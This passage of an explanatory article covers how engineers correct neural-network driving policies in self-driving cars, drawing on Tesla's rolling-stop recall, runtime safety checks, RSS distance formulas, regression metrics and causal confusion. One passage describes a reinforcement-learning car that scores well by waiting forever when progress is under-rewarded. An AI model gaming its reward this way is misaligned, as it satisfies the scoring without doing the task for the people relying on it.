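# Correcting learned driving behaviour and checking for regressions in neural systems

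## What is being corrected when a car has learned to drive?

The software in a self-driving car takes readings from cameras and other sensors and computes, many times a second, how to steer, accelerate and brake. For more than two decades, engineers built that software largely from explicit rules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) dates the shift away from this approach to 2024 and 2025, when neural networks trained on recordings from large fleets began to outperform rule-based designs. A neural network drives by doing arithmetic with a very large set of numbers, none of which individually corresponds to a traffic rule. Engineers correcting such a car therefore have no rule to rewrite. They have to change what the car does in the situations where it goes wrong, then check whether its behaviour has also changed in other situations.

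At a stop sign on a side road, the car should stop, wait until the way is clear, and then pull out. Suppose it always stops but sometimes pulls out in front of a cyclist coming from the left.

### The same behaviour as a rule and as weights

Chao (2019), in *Autonomous Driving*, describes a University of Waterloo research car that chose its manoeuvres with about 150 hand-written rules. The simplest stop-sign rule proposes the manoeuvre "decelerate to halt" when the car is approaching an intersection and a stop sign applies to it. Other rules may propose different manoeuvres at the same time, and the car chooses the most urgent one, regardless of how many rules propose each. The fixed order, from most to least urgent, is emergency stop, stop, yield, decelerate to halt, overtake, follow the vehicle ahead, and drive at the target speed. The yield manoeuvre also includes a list of the road users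 the car is yielding to, which helps engineers see afterwards why the car stopped.

If this car pulled out in front of a cyclist, an engineer could look up which rules had fired. If the yield rule covered cars and pedestrians but not bicycles, the engineer could add bicycles and rerun the tests. Rules can also have unexpected effects. One of Chao's rules allows only one road user at a time to count as the leading one, so two vehicles side by side in a wide lane can trigger an emergency stop, but anyone can find the cause by reading the rule.

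A vehicle's policy is the whole function that maps what it senses to a planned path or a control action. A policy can be made of hand-written rules or a neural network. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural-network policy trained at comma.ai, a company that makes driver-assistance software. The policy takes the last two seconds of camera images and outputs a desired path curvature and acceleration, which it computes through layers of multiplication and addition. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine the result. NVIDIA's open-source driving model Alpamayo has on the order of 10 billion weights, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez.

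A learned policy is a function π with weights *w* that turns a history of observations *h* into an action π<sub>w</sub>(*h*). Waiting for the cyclist is an action this function produces for certain histories. The same weights also help produce the stop at a red light and the gap behind a lorry. A developer who wants the car to wait needs a new function that produces different actions for the histories with the cyclist in them and equally good actions for all other histories, which nobody can list in full.

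### How training sets the weights

Developers train driving policies mainly with imitation learning and reinforcement learning, which *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) calls the most prominent approaches in the field.

Imitation learning trains a network to copy human drivers. For each of an enormous number of recorded moments, the training program compares the network's action with the human's and shifts the weights slightly to shrink the difference. The network is not taught the rules of right of way. It learns whatever in the recordings goes together with waiting, which need not be the cyclist the driver was waiting for. For instance, a car that is standing still in a recording is nearly always still standing a moment later, so a network can score well by learning that a stopped car stays stopped. The resulting car stops at a sign and never leaves. Researchers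 call this the inertia problem. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) counts a case of it in its tests when the simulated car has not moved for the last eight seconds before time runs out.

Copying has another weakness, which is central to the work of Goff and colleagues. A policy's actions determine what it sees next. If the car stops a metre too far forward, it sees the junction from a position that is rare in recordings of human driving, and its next action is likely to be a little worse. These small errors compound until the car is in a situation unlike anything in its training data.

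In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, usually in a simulator, and receives rewards and penalties for what follows. Training then adjusts the weights to make actions that led to higher totals more likely. At the stop sign, a designer might penalise a collision heavily and reward progress along the route. If the reward for progress is too small, the car can score well by waiting forever. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common sequence in which developers first imitate human driving to get a competent policy and then use reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous situations. Training can also combine features of both methods. Goff and colleagues let their policy drive in a simulator, so that its training includes the consequences of its own mistakes, but they train it to match the actions of a second network that has access to where the human driver ended up.

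### Modular, end-to-end and mixed systems

How much of a car's behaviour comes from learned weights depends on how its makers divide up the work. A modular system has separate parts for perception, prediction and planning, each learned or hand-written. When such a car pulls out in front of the cyclist, engineers can ask whether the perception part missed the bicycle, the prediction part wrongly predicted that it would turn off, or the planner produced a bad plan from the right information. They can then replace only the faulty part, although the parts downstream may have come to depend on how the old one behaved.

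An end-to-end system consists of one trained network, or a chain of networks trained together, that maps sensor data to a driving plan. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) complain in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that the term "end-to-end" has become overloaded. In its narrowest sense, it covers a network that turns camera images directly into steering. Many current systems still produce intermediate results, such as a map of the surroundings or a list of detected objects. The survey counts these systems as end-to-end because training adjusts all of their parts to improve the final driving plan. An engineer can check whether a cyclist is on the list of detected objects, but changing how the network produces that list may also change the plan.

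Mixed systems are common on the road. The policy that Goff and colleagues tested with users controlled only the steering, while a conventional cruise control handled speed using radar and a detector for the vehicle ahead, so engineers would fix a braking fault in ordinary code and a steering fault in the network's weights. NVIDIA's design, as Nebot and Berrio Perez describe it, runs an end-to-end policy beside a classical rule-based one and switches to the classical one when a monitor detects a drop in confidence. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the robotaxi company trains its components together but also has them output explicit objects and road features, and a separate onboard layer verifies each planned path.

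Outsiders know only part of this, because companies choose what to publish. Jones (2025), covering that Waymo post in Semafor's *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, wrote that the company had revealed "a little more of its secret sauce". Guan, Liu and colleagues excluded proprietary systems from their survey when there was too little technical detail to compare them. Tesla replaced its hand-written driving code with an end-to-end network in 2024. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, its head of AI presents the single network as the company's advantage over modular rivals. But Nebot and Berrio Perez could cite only unnamed "reports" for the internal structure of a later version.

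The published descriptions are also part of a commercial argument. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software warns of the risks in competitors' single end-to-end systems. Waymo's own checking layer is also partly learned. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls it an "AI-based safety system" that tests plans against physical constraints and traffic laws. Waymo has not made public how much of it engineers could correct by editing a rule.

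### Four places to make a correction

If a car pulls out in front of cyclists, its developer can change the training data or objective, edit the weights directly, add a component that alters the policy's output, or change the limits on where and when the car may drive.

A developer can change the data by collecting or generating examples of cars waiting for cyclists, or change the objective by raising the penalty for cutting a cyclist off, and then train again. If training starts from the existing network, this is fine-tuning. Waymo describes a routine of this kind, in which an automated critic flags poor driving, the company generates better alternatives as training data, and the retrained policy goes through simulation and a safety review before release. The developer has much less control over which weights change than over what goes into training, so the car may lose an older ability,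 an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

A model edit changes the weights more directly. The developer identifies the weights that affect the faulty behaviour and makes a small change to them, aiming to leave everything else unchanged.

Some corrections leave the network untouched and act on what comes out of it. A runtime check is hand-written or verified software that inspects the planned path while the car is driving and can override it, for example by holding the brakes while a bicycle is in the junction. The added component can also be a learned one. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, freeze the original policy π and add a correction δ behind a gate *g*:

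π<sub>r</sub>(*s*) = π(*s*) + *g*(*s*) δ(*s*)

Here *s* is the current state of the car and its surroundings. When the gate is closed, *g* is 0 and the corrected policy π<sub>r</sub> gives exactly the old output. When the gate is open, *g* is 1 and the correction applies. The method therefore depends on the gate opening in the right states.

The operator can also keep the car away from the problem. Engineers use the term operational design domain for the conditions in which a system may drive, such as certain streets, weather or hours. Waymo began its Austin service inside a fixed boundary and widened it as data came in, but an operator can also shrink a boundary. Closing the side road to the car until a better version is ready protects the cyclists there immediately. The closure doesn't change the policy, though, so the car may still pull out in front of cyclists at a similar junction that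 nobody has thought to exclude.

### Counting what a correction breaks

In software engineering, a regression is a behaviour that was correct in the old version and is wrong in the new one. To find regressions, testers run both versions on the same cases and compare the results one by one. The table shows ten invented cases for the stop-sign car, before and after a correction that made it more careful around bicycles.

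| | Test case | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop sign, empty junction | pass | pass | |
| 2 | Stop sign, car crossing from the left | pass | pass | |
| 3 | Stop sign, cyclist crossing from the left | fail | pass | fixed |
| 4 | Stop sign, cyclist crossing at dusk | fail | pass | fixed |
| 5 | Stop sign, pedestrian stepping off the kerb | pass | pass | |
| 6 | Stop sign, cyclist emerging from behind a van | fail | pass | fixed |
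| 7 | Stop sign, cyclist standing on the pavement | pass | fail: never pulls out | negative flip |
| 8 | Four-way stop, the car's turn to go | pass | pass | |
| 9 | Red light turning green | pass | pass | |
| 10 | Green light, cyclist waiting in a side road | pass | fail: brakes hard | negative flip |

The new version passes eight cases and the old one seven, so the update improves the overall score. It also fixes all three of the old failures. But cases 7 and 10 are negative flips, individual test cases that the old version passed and the new version fails. They probably belong to one regression, since in both the car has become too cautious around a stationary bicycle.

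The term comes from work on image classifiers at Amazon by Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020). *Positive-Congruent Training* defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of all cases, which here is 2 out of 10, or 20%. The retention rate is the share of previously correct cases that are still correct, here 5 out of 7, or about 71%. Guan and Li report that with their gated correction, 1,451 of the 1,464 simulated scenarios that the original policy had handled safely stayed safe, a retention rate of 99.1%. They list the repair rate separately, at 117 of the 244 scenarios that had been unsafe.

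An overall score can stay the same while many individual results change. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the same image network, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of them. If those differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on about one test image in twenty and correct as many others, leaving the accuracy unchanged.

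Whether a policy passes can depend on how it is tested. In open-loop evaluation, testers feed the policy a recording and compare its planned path with the recorded one, and the plan has no effect on what happens next. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy's actions change the situation it faces next, in a simulator or on a road. The car that never leaves the stop sign makes only a brief error in a replay, because the recorded human pulls away after a few seconds and the policy receives images from a moving car again. In a closed loop, the car stays at the sign. Goff and colleagues tested three policies both ways. The one trained only on recordings had the smallest open-loop error but passed just 5 of 24 closed-loop tests of lane-keeping and 8 of 20 of lane changes, while the other two passed all or nearly all of them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop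 Driving?*, compared published results for seven driving systems and found no significant correlation between distance from the recorded path and closed-loop performance. A newer open-loop score that accounts for collisions and progress predicted closed-loop performance much better across eight systems, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

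## Why can a rule not simply be added?

Tesla corrected the driving of 53,822 cars by switching off a single function that let them roll slowly through junctions where every approach has a stop sign. The cars were running Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. Tesla explained the function in a recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*, 2022).

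A car would roll through a junction at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h) if seven conditions held. The driver had to have enabled the function, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction. The car needed a sufficient view, and every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

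Tesla introduced the function in an update in October 2020. It met the regulator twice in January 2022 and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. It planned to send new software in early February that disabled the function, and stated that later versions would keep it disabled. Tesla knew of no crashes related to the function.

Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, objected in *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* (brad, 2022) that rolling through a deserted junction is safe because a car at that speed can stop in about a foot. He added in the comments that the prototype did thousands of illegal and dangerous things, and that the rolling stop was the only deliberate one. Programmers could disable it because they had written it as a function with named conditions, but they had no such switch for the accidental faults.

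### From 300,000 lines of code to a network

Tesla switched to an end-to-end network in 2024. According to its release note for version 12, which Not Tesla App's *Update 2023.44.30.12 (FSD 12.1.2)* reproduces, a single network trained on millions of video clips replaced "over 300k lines of explicit C++ code" in the software for city streets. This is the figure people usually quote. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave the number as 330,000 on an earnings call in January 2024 (Rev, 2024). Tesla is the only source for both figures.

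The change was also narrower than some later accounts suggest. The release note for version 12 covers only city streets, although Nebot and Berrio Perez write that the version replaced the entire driving stack. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla did not move to a fully end-to-end network until the end of September 2024. The company also did not claim to have removed every rule. Its shareholder update, reproduced in Shacknews' *Tesla (TSLA) Q4 2023 earnings results and conference call transcript*, describes a system that uses AI to "influence" the steering wheel, pedals and indicators instead of hard-coding every behaviour.

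Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* (2024) relayed early reports from Tesla's internal test fleet that the new version drove more smoothly in some situations and worse in others.

The new design also changed how Tesla could keep the rolling stop disabled. If drivers in the training clips rolled through quiet stop signs, a network trained to imitate them would tend to do the same. Tesla could choose different clips or add a check outside the network, but it could no longer rely on disabling a function with seven conditions.

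### Why the weights have no place for a rule

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In a rule-based car, a programmer could write this as "if there is a school bus ahead and its red lights are flashing, stop". A programmer who tried to write the same rule into a network's weights would run into three problems.

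Each weight contributes to the car's behaviour in many situations. Imagine one unit near the end of a network, whose activation *x* is a number that depends on what the cameras see. The network multiplies *x* by a weight *w* and adds the result to a braking score. Raising *w* by 0.5 therefore raises the braking score by 0.5 × *x* in every scene, whether or not it contains a school bus. With invented activations, the effect might look like this:

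| Scene | Activation *x* | Increase in braking score |
|---|---|---|
| School bus, red lights flashing | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Yellow lorry with its hazard lights on | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Roadworks with a flashing beacon | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| School bus driving normally | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Empty road | 0 | 0 |

The change makes the car more likely to stop for the bus, but also more likely to brake for the lorry and the roadworks. In a real network, the altered score may pass through further layers, so the effects are harder to work out than in this table.

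The network may also have no variable that matches the words of the rule. Tesla's programmers could refer to "all-way stop" or "speed limit" because their software computed both and stored them under known names. An end-to-end network receives pixel values and develops whatever internal quantities help it match its training examples. If it has seen few school buses, it may treat one as just a large stopped vehicle. Developers can train the network to output a "school bus with flashing lights" label, but the label does not affect the driving plan until something connects the two.

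Even a correctly connected rule needs a priority relative to the other rules. Suppose a school bus has stopped just beyond a level crossing, and stopping at the usual distance would leave the car on the tracks. Engineers of the University of Waterloo car could look up which manoeuvre takes priority in its fixed order of manoeuvres. A network has no such list and settles conflicts through the combined effect of its weights, so a programmer cannot insert a new rule above one and below another. Priorities can also cause problems in deployed systems, as Waymo found with its school bus fix.

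A developer can turn a rule against passing a stopped school bus into a training penalty, but the penalty affects the weights only through the examples used in training. The finished network may still break the rule in situations unlike those examples.

### Rules that act from outside

Engineers can still apply a rule to the network's output despite these problems. The simplest runtime check is a trajectory checker. It steps along the planned path for the next few seconds, comparing the vehicle's position with the road edge and the predicted positions of other road users, and its speed with the speed limit. If the path fails, the checker can switch to the next candidate path or brake.

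*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) describes a more formal method. Engineers write a safety requirement in logic and build a simplified model of the surroundings. For every state in the model, a program then works out which actions allow the car to remain safe whatever the surroundings do next. The shield this produces can remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. At the stop sign, if a cyclist will arrive in three seconds and the car needs four to clear the junction, the shield removes "pull out" and leaves "wait". The guarantee covers only the model, so it fails if cyclists can do something the model leaves out.

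A predictive safety filter works with continuous actions such as steering and acceleration. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, have the filter solve a small optimisation problem at every step. If the policy proposes action *u*<sub>π</sub>, the filter applies the action *u* that minimises

‖*u* − *u*<sub>π</sub>‖²

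on the condition that, after *u*, a plan still exists that respects all the limits and ends in a safe state, such as standing still before the stop line. If the proposed action meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change that does. If it can find no suitable plan, it falls back on the rest of the last one it found.

### A safe following distance, step by step

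Responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS, expresses some of the rules of careful driving as formulas. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Its best-known formula gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the vehicle ahead:

*d*<sub>min</sub> = *v*<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*<sub>min</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / (2*b*<sub>max</sub>)

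Here *v*<sub>r</sub> is the speed of the rear car and *v*<sub>f</sub> the speed of the front vehicle. The rear car's response time is ρ, and *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*<sub>min</sub>, while the front vehicle brakes at no more than *b*<sub>max</sub>. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case. The last term is the shortest distance in which the front vehicle could stop. The safe gap is the first distance minus the second, or zero if the result is negative.

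Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*<sub>min</sub> = 4 m/s² and *b*<sub>max</sub> = 8 m/s². In the first half-second, the car behind covers 10 m at its initial speed, plus 0.25 m if it accelerates, which brings it to 21 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 21² / 8 = 55.1 m, so it needs a total of 65.4 m to stop. The vehicle in front can stop in 20² / 16 = 25 m, so the safe gap is the difference, 40.4 m.

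Suppose the car is 50 m behind a lorry when a van doing 15 m/s pulls into the space, 45 m ahead. The van can stop in 14.1 m, which raises the safe gap to 51.3 m. The policy may output a constant speed, but the check requires the car to start braking within half a second.

| Moment | Car's speed | Speed of vehicle ahead | Actual gap | Safe gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the lorry | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 50 m | 40.4 m | Policy drives |
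| Van pulls in | 20 m/s | 15 m/s | 45 m | 51.3 m | Check requires braking |
| One second later | 18 m/s | 15 m/s | 40.5 m | 40.3 m | Policy drives again |

In the last row, the car has held its speed for half a second and then braked at 4 m/s² for another half second. The check briefly overrode the network and then returned control to it, without changing the network's weights.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If engineers assume that the car will brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the safe gap behind the lorry falls from 40.4 m to 12.8 m. A short gap is dangerous if the road turns out to be wet, but other drivers are more likely to cut into a long one, and each of them can make the car brake again. The formula also does not cover a front vehicle that stops faster than its brakes allow, for example by hitting a wall.

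### The costs of an outside rule

A runtime check can act only on what the car perceives. If the perception network misses the van, the check has no gap to measure. If the network overestimates the lorry's speed by 10%, at 22 m/s instead of 20, the calculated safe gap shrinks from 40.4 m to 35.1 m. Developers can give the check its own sensor, such as radar, which measures distance and speed directly. But radar can't detect a school bus's lights, so a rule about them still depends on a trained detector.

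Even a speed-limit rule may depend on perception. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom, describes a setting in Tesla's system that adapts the car's speed to other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. Any rule that allows a percentage over the detected limit also relies on the car detecting that limit correctly. If the car reads 80 km/h on a 50 km/h road, a 10% margin permits 88 km/h.

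Checks also intervene when nothing is wrong. Suppose a check runs ten times a second and intervenes wrongly once in a million runs. It will brake for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, that is about 360 times a day, and each time the driver behind could run into the car. Engineers can make the check less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers.

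An intervention can also put the policy in a situation that was rare in its training data. Human drivers seldom brake sharply halfway through a turn and stay there, so recordings contain few examples of how to continue. The inertia problem could make this worse, because a car that the check stops for a cyclist may never move off again. Developers can include the check in the simulator during training so that the policy learns to continue after an override, but that means retraining the network. They could instead replace the brake command with a learned correction that acts only in selected states, as Guan and Li do with their gate.

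### Rule-based planners on nuPlan

Rules can plan driving as well as veto a network's plans. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) built a rule-based planner that outperformed the learned planners they compared it with on nuPlan, a benchmark that turns recorded city driving into closed-loop simulations. nuPlan gives planners a map and the labelled positions of nearby road users instead of camera images, which removes most of the perception problem.

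The planner follows the centre of its lane. At each step it combines five target speeds with three sideways positions to make 15 candidate paths. It simulates each path, scores it for collisions, progress and comfort, and chooses the best. It scored 93 out of 100 when the surrounding vehicles repeated their recorded movements and 92 when they reacted to the car. The best earlier learned planner in the comparison scored 73 and 72. The researchers won the 2023 nuPlan competition with a version that also used a small network to adjust the later part of the path. The network brought the planned path much closer to the recorded one but did not improve the closed-loop scores.

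Learned planners have since caught up, in several cases with help from rules. In *PLUTO*, Cheng, Chen and Chen (2024) reported the first learned planner to beat the 2023 planner, though only narrowly. Its final step simulates the network's candidate paths and scores them with rules. In *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that adding a rule-based refinement step raised their network's score from about 90 to 94 with recorded traffic and from about 83 to 93 with reacting traffic. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) came close without such a step, scoring about 91 in both kinds of traffic with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

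The high scores come from fairly ordinary driving. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, added rarer problems to nuPlan scenes, such as roadworks and crashed vehicles in the lane. Neither the rule-based nor the learned planners could drive through them safely. The 2023 planner considers only paths along its own lane, so it cannot get round a vehicle blocking it. An engineer can see that limitation in the design and add paths that change lane, but every new kind of obstacle may need another addition.

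These results suggest that a car can use both rules and learning. Zheng and colleagues' refinement step improved a learned planner without changing its weights. But it had accurate positions for every nearby vehicle, which a car on the road does not have.

### Tesla's argument to European regulators

Tesla has made a stronger claim about rules in Europe, where it needs exemptions from UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems that control both steering and speed. It argues its case in *Article 39*, an online collection of evidence named after the EU provision for exempting new technology. Tesla says that its network learns by imitating good human driving and chooses a path through "continuous probabilistic optimization", and that this makes the system incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations".

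The argument is mistaken because a limit on what the car may do doesn't depend on how the car chooses its actions. A limit on sideways acceleration, for example, applies to the car's movement, which an inspector can measure without knowing whether a network or a hand-written program produced it. At speed *v* in a bend of radius *r*, sideways acceleration is *v*²/*r*, so a limit of 3 m/s² in a bend with a 30 m radius means a top speed of 9.5 m/s, or 34 km/h. A few lines of code outside the network could hold the car to that speed.

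Tesla's five requests are also mostly about permission. The company wants the car to start manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself without asking the driver to hold the wheel, both on motorways and on other roads. It wants these manoeuvres to go ahead whatever the driver-monitoring system detects. The remaining requests would let the car corner harder than the regulation allows and exceed the detected speed limit in some traffic. A car with hand-written software would need the same exemptions.

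Tesla's better argument is that the limits stop the car from making safe and intuitive moves. A car that keeps rigidly to a misread limit could obstruct the traffic around it. Tesla examined 708 European samples in which the system exceeded the detected speed limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. This is evidence that the network keeps pace with other drivers, but Tesla did not test whether a capped car would have been less safe. Tesla's own figures suggest that a cornering limit would seldom matter. Cars using the system had 55–75% fewer events at or above 3 m/s² than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, although Tesla cautions that its fleet comparisons do not adjust for weather or traffic density.

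Tesla's critics have mostly raised other objections. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, focuses on human supervision, arguing that drivers supervise a system less well the more capable it appears. It also objects to hands-off driving in cities and to a committee process closed to the public, and reproduces a driver's post about a Tesla that crossed a solid white line on a Dutch road. ETSC's letter to the Dutch vehicle authority, *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), adds that the system appears to go beyond even the planned amendments to Regulation 171. These objections concern what the car should be allowed to do, and ETSC does not address the claim that a network is incompatible with rules.

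Tesla's later changes are more direct evidence against that claim. The system had let drivers set a margin of up to 50% above the speed limit. In November 2026, RDW, the Dutch authority, approved changes that cut the maximum to 10%. Tesla had requested the changes, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). On a French motorway with a limit of 130 km/h, the top speed would fall from a theoretical 195 km/h to 143 km/h (Tesla Mag, *De +50 % à +10 %*, 2026). The margin also returns to zero each time the car starts. RDW examined the changes and found no adverse effect on the car's driving, according to Tesla Mag. A further restriction requires drivers to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

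Tesla and RDW have not explained how the software enforces the speed cap. It could check the network's output or give the network a maximum speed as an input. Either way, Tesla has agreed to apply an explicit numerical rule to a learned driving system.

Developers cannot write a rule into a driving network's weights, but they can correct its driving with rules that run outside it. Rules about speed, distance and cornering can work this way as long as the car measures those quantities accurately. A rule about school buses needs a learned detector to recognise the bus and its lights, and if that detector fails, developers again have to correct a neural network.

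## Why is it hard to find the cause of a learned driver's mistake?

Engineers debug ordinary code by reproducing the failure, locating the code responsible, changing it and running the test again. This often works even in complicated machines. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in self-driving heavy vehicles, cites a study that sorted 499 bugs in two open-source driving systems into 13 root causes. It also cites a study of 221 robotics bugs, which found that a failure often involves several components even when the fix is in a single file.

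Each step of finding the cause is harder when a neural network drives the car. Suppose the car has pulled out in front of a cyclist. Engineers can feed the recorded camera images back into the network and get the same plan. But once they change something, the car moves differently from the recording, and they need a simulator to generate what the cameras would have seen. They also have no written rule to look up that would explain the plan. If they retrain, the new network may also differ in ways unrelated to cyclists, so a successful retest may not prove that they found the cause.

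### Learning the wrong cue

Causal confusion occurs when an imitator relies on a cue that accompanies the right action but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera view that includes the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a network can match the recorded driving almost perfectly by braking when the light is on. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light comes on only when the car is already braking.

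They support this with results from another team's experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two identical networks learned to drive from overhead images, but one also received the car's past positions. The network with the extra information predicted held-out driving data better. But when it drove, it averaged 6.49 collisions and 2.94 interventions, compared with 3.38 and 1.30 for the other network. Results varied widely between runs, but the network with less information also did better on the distance measure.

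Ordinary test scores can hide the problem. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light while a camera records ten frames a second. A network that always repeats its last action is right in 299 of the 300 frames, or 99.7% of the time, but never sets off. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, traced this failure to set off, known as the inertia problem, to this kind of causal confusion in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

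de Haan and colleagues' remedy is also a method of diagnosis. If a policy has *n* possible cues, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations it could rely on, or 1,024 for ten cues. They trained one network to act with any combination of cues hidden. They then let it act, or asked an expert about the situations where the combinations disagreed most, to find out which cues mattered. This requires separating the input into distinct cues first, which is difficult with camera images.

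In current planners, the misleading cue is often the car's own speed and acceleration, known as its ego status. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that models can reach competitive driving scores using only ego status and navigation instructions. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the problem to designs that give the planner direct access to ego status, and separates the two in its own design. But a network may still recover the car's motion from the images. *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) describes a car-following network that inferred the car's past movement from shifts in irrelevant background features between frames.

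*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes much of the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results to causal confusion. Its remedy raised a standard planner's success rate on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, to 48.64%, well ahead of earlier systems. *MOVER* (2026) reported 78.18% for one of the planners it used for comparison. Closed-loop driving has improved, but a success rate doesn't measure how many of the remaining failures happen because the planner relied on the wrong cue.

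Researchers can measure the influence of each input more directly. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a planner that uses one front camera, the car's recent motion and a route instruction. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the planner's internal activations *x* as

*x* ≈ *Dz*

where the columns of *D* are learned patterns, called features, and *z* lists how strongly each is active. Most entries of *z* are zero, and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing. Gagvani and colleagues combined 9,000 images with different instructions and motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, or 32.8% including its interactions with the other inputs. The remaining two-thirds came from the instruction and the motion history.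 The planner was not ignoring the road, however. In one scene, it planned to stop when the researchers edited a green light to red.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They tested the copies on ordinary and degraded images.

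| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary images, but their scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary images barely predicted its score on degraded images. Larger models first trained on a much bigger set of images showed the same pattern.

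If the recordings favour a wrong cue, as in causal confusion, every network trained on them is likely to learn it. An underspecified training procedure can instead produce networks that rely on different cues. One may use the cyclist's wheels and another the rider's outline, so an explanation that engineers find for one version may be wrong for the next.

Evidence from driving is mixed on how much results vary between training runs. Codevilla and colleagues found that success rates could vary by up to 42% across 12 training seeds. In *CLOVER* (2026), three copies of the planner scored 94.488, 94.502 and 94.492 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths in recorded scenes. But those scores are averages over thousands of scenes, and averages can hide differences. Yan and colleagues' two image classifiers had equal averages but disagreed on a tenth of their cases. *MOVER* warns against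 interpreting differences of a few millimetres in path error between separately trained models.

Chance in testing can also look like a difference in training. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained robot-arm policies on identical demonstrations with different random seeds. With 100 demonstrations, one policy succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and another in none, and the second failed all 10 again when retested. With 200 demonstrations, a policy that had succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts succeeded in only 2 six days later, without any retraining.

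The stop-sign car's engineers therefore need more than one successful retest. If 30% of retrained copies would pass the cyclist test without new cyclist data, a single pass would be weak evidence that the data helped. Three separately trained copies would all pass without the new data only 2.7% of the time, but training each one costs money.

### Changes that spread

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley and colleagues at Google, 2015) sums up entanglement as "changing anything changes everything". If developers change one input to a learned model and retrain it, the model may use all its other inputs differently.

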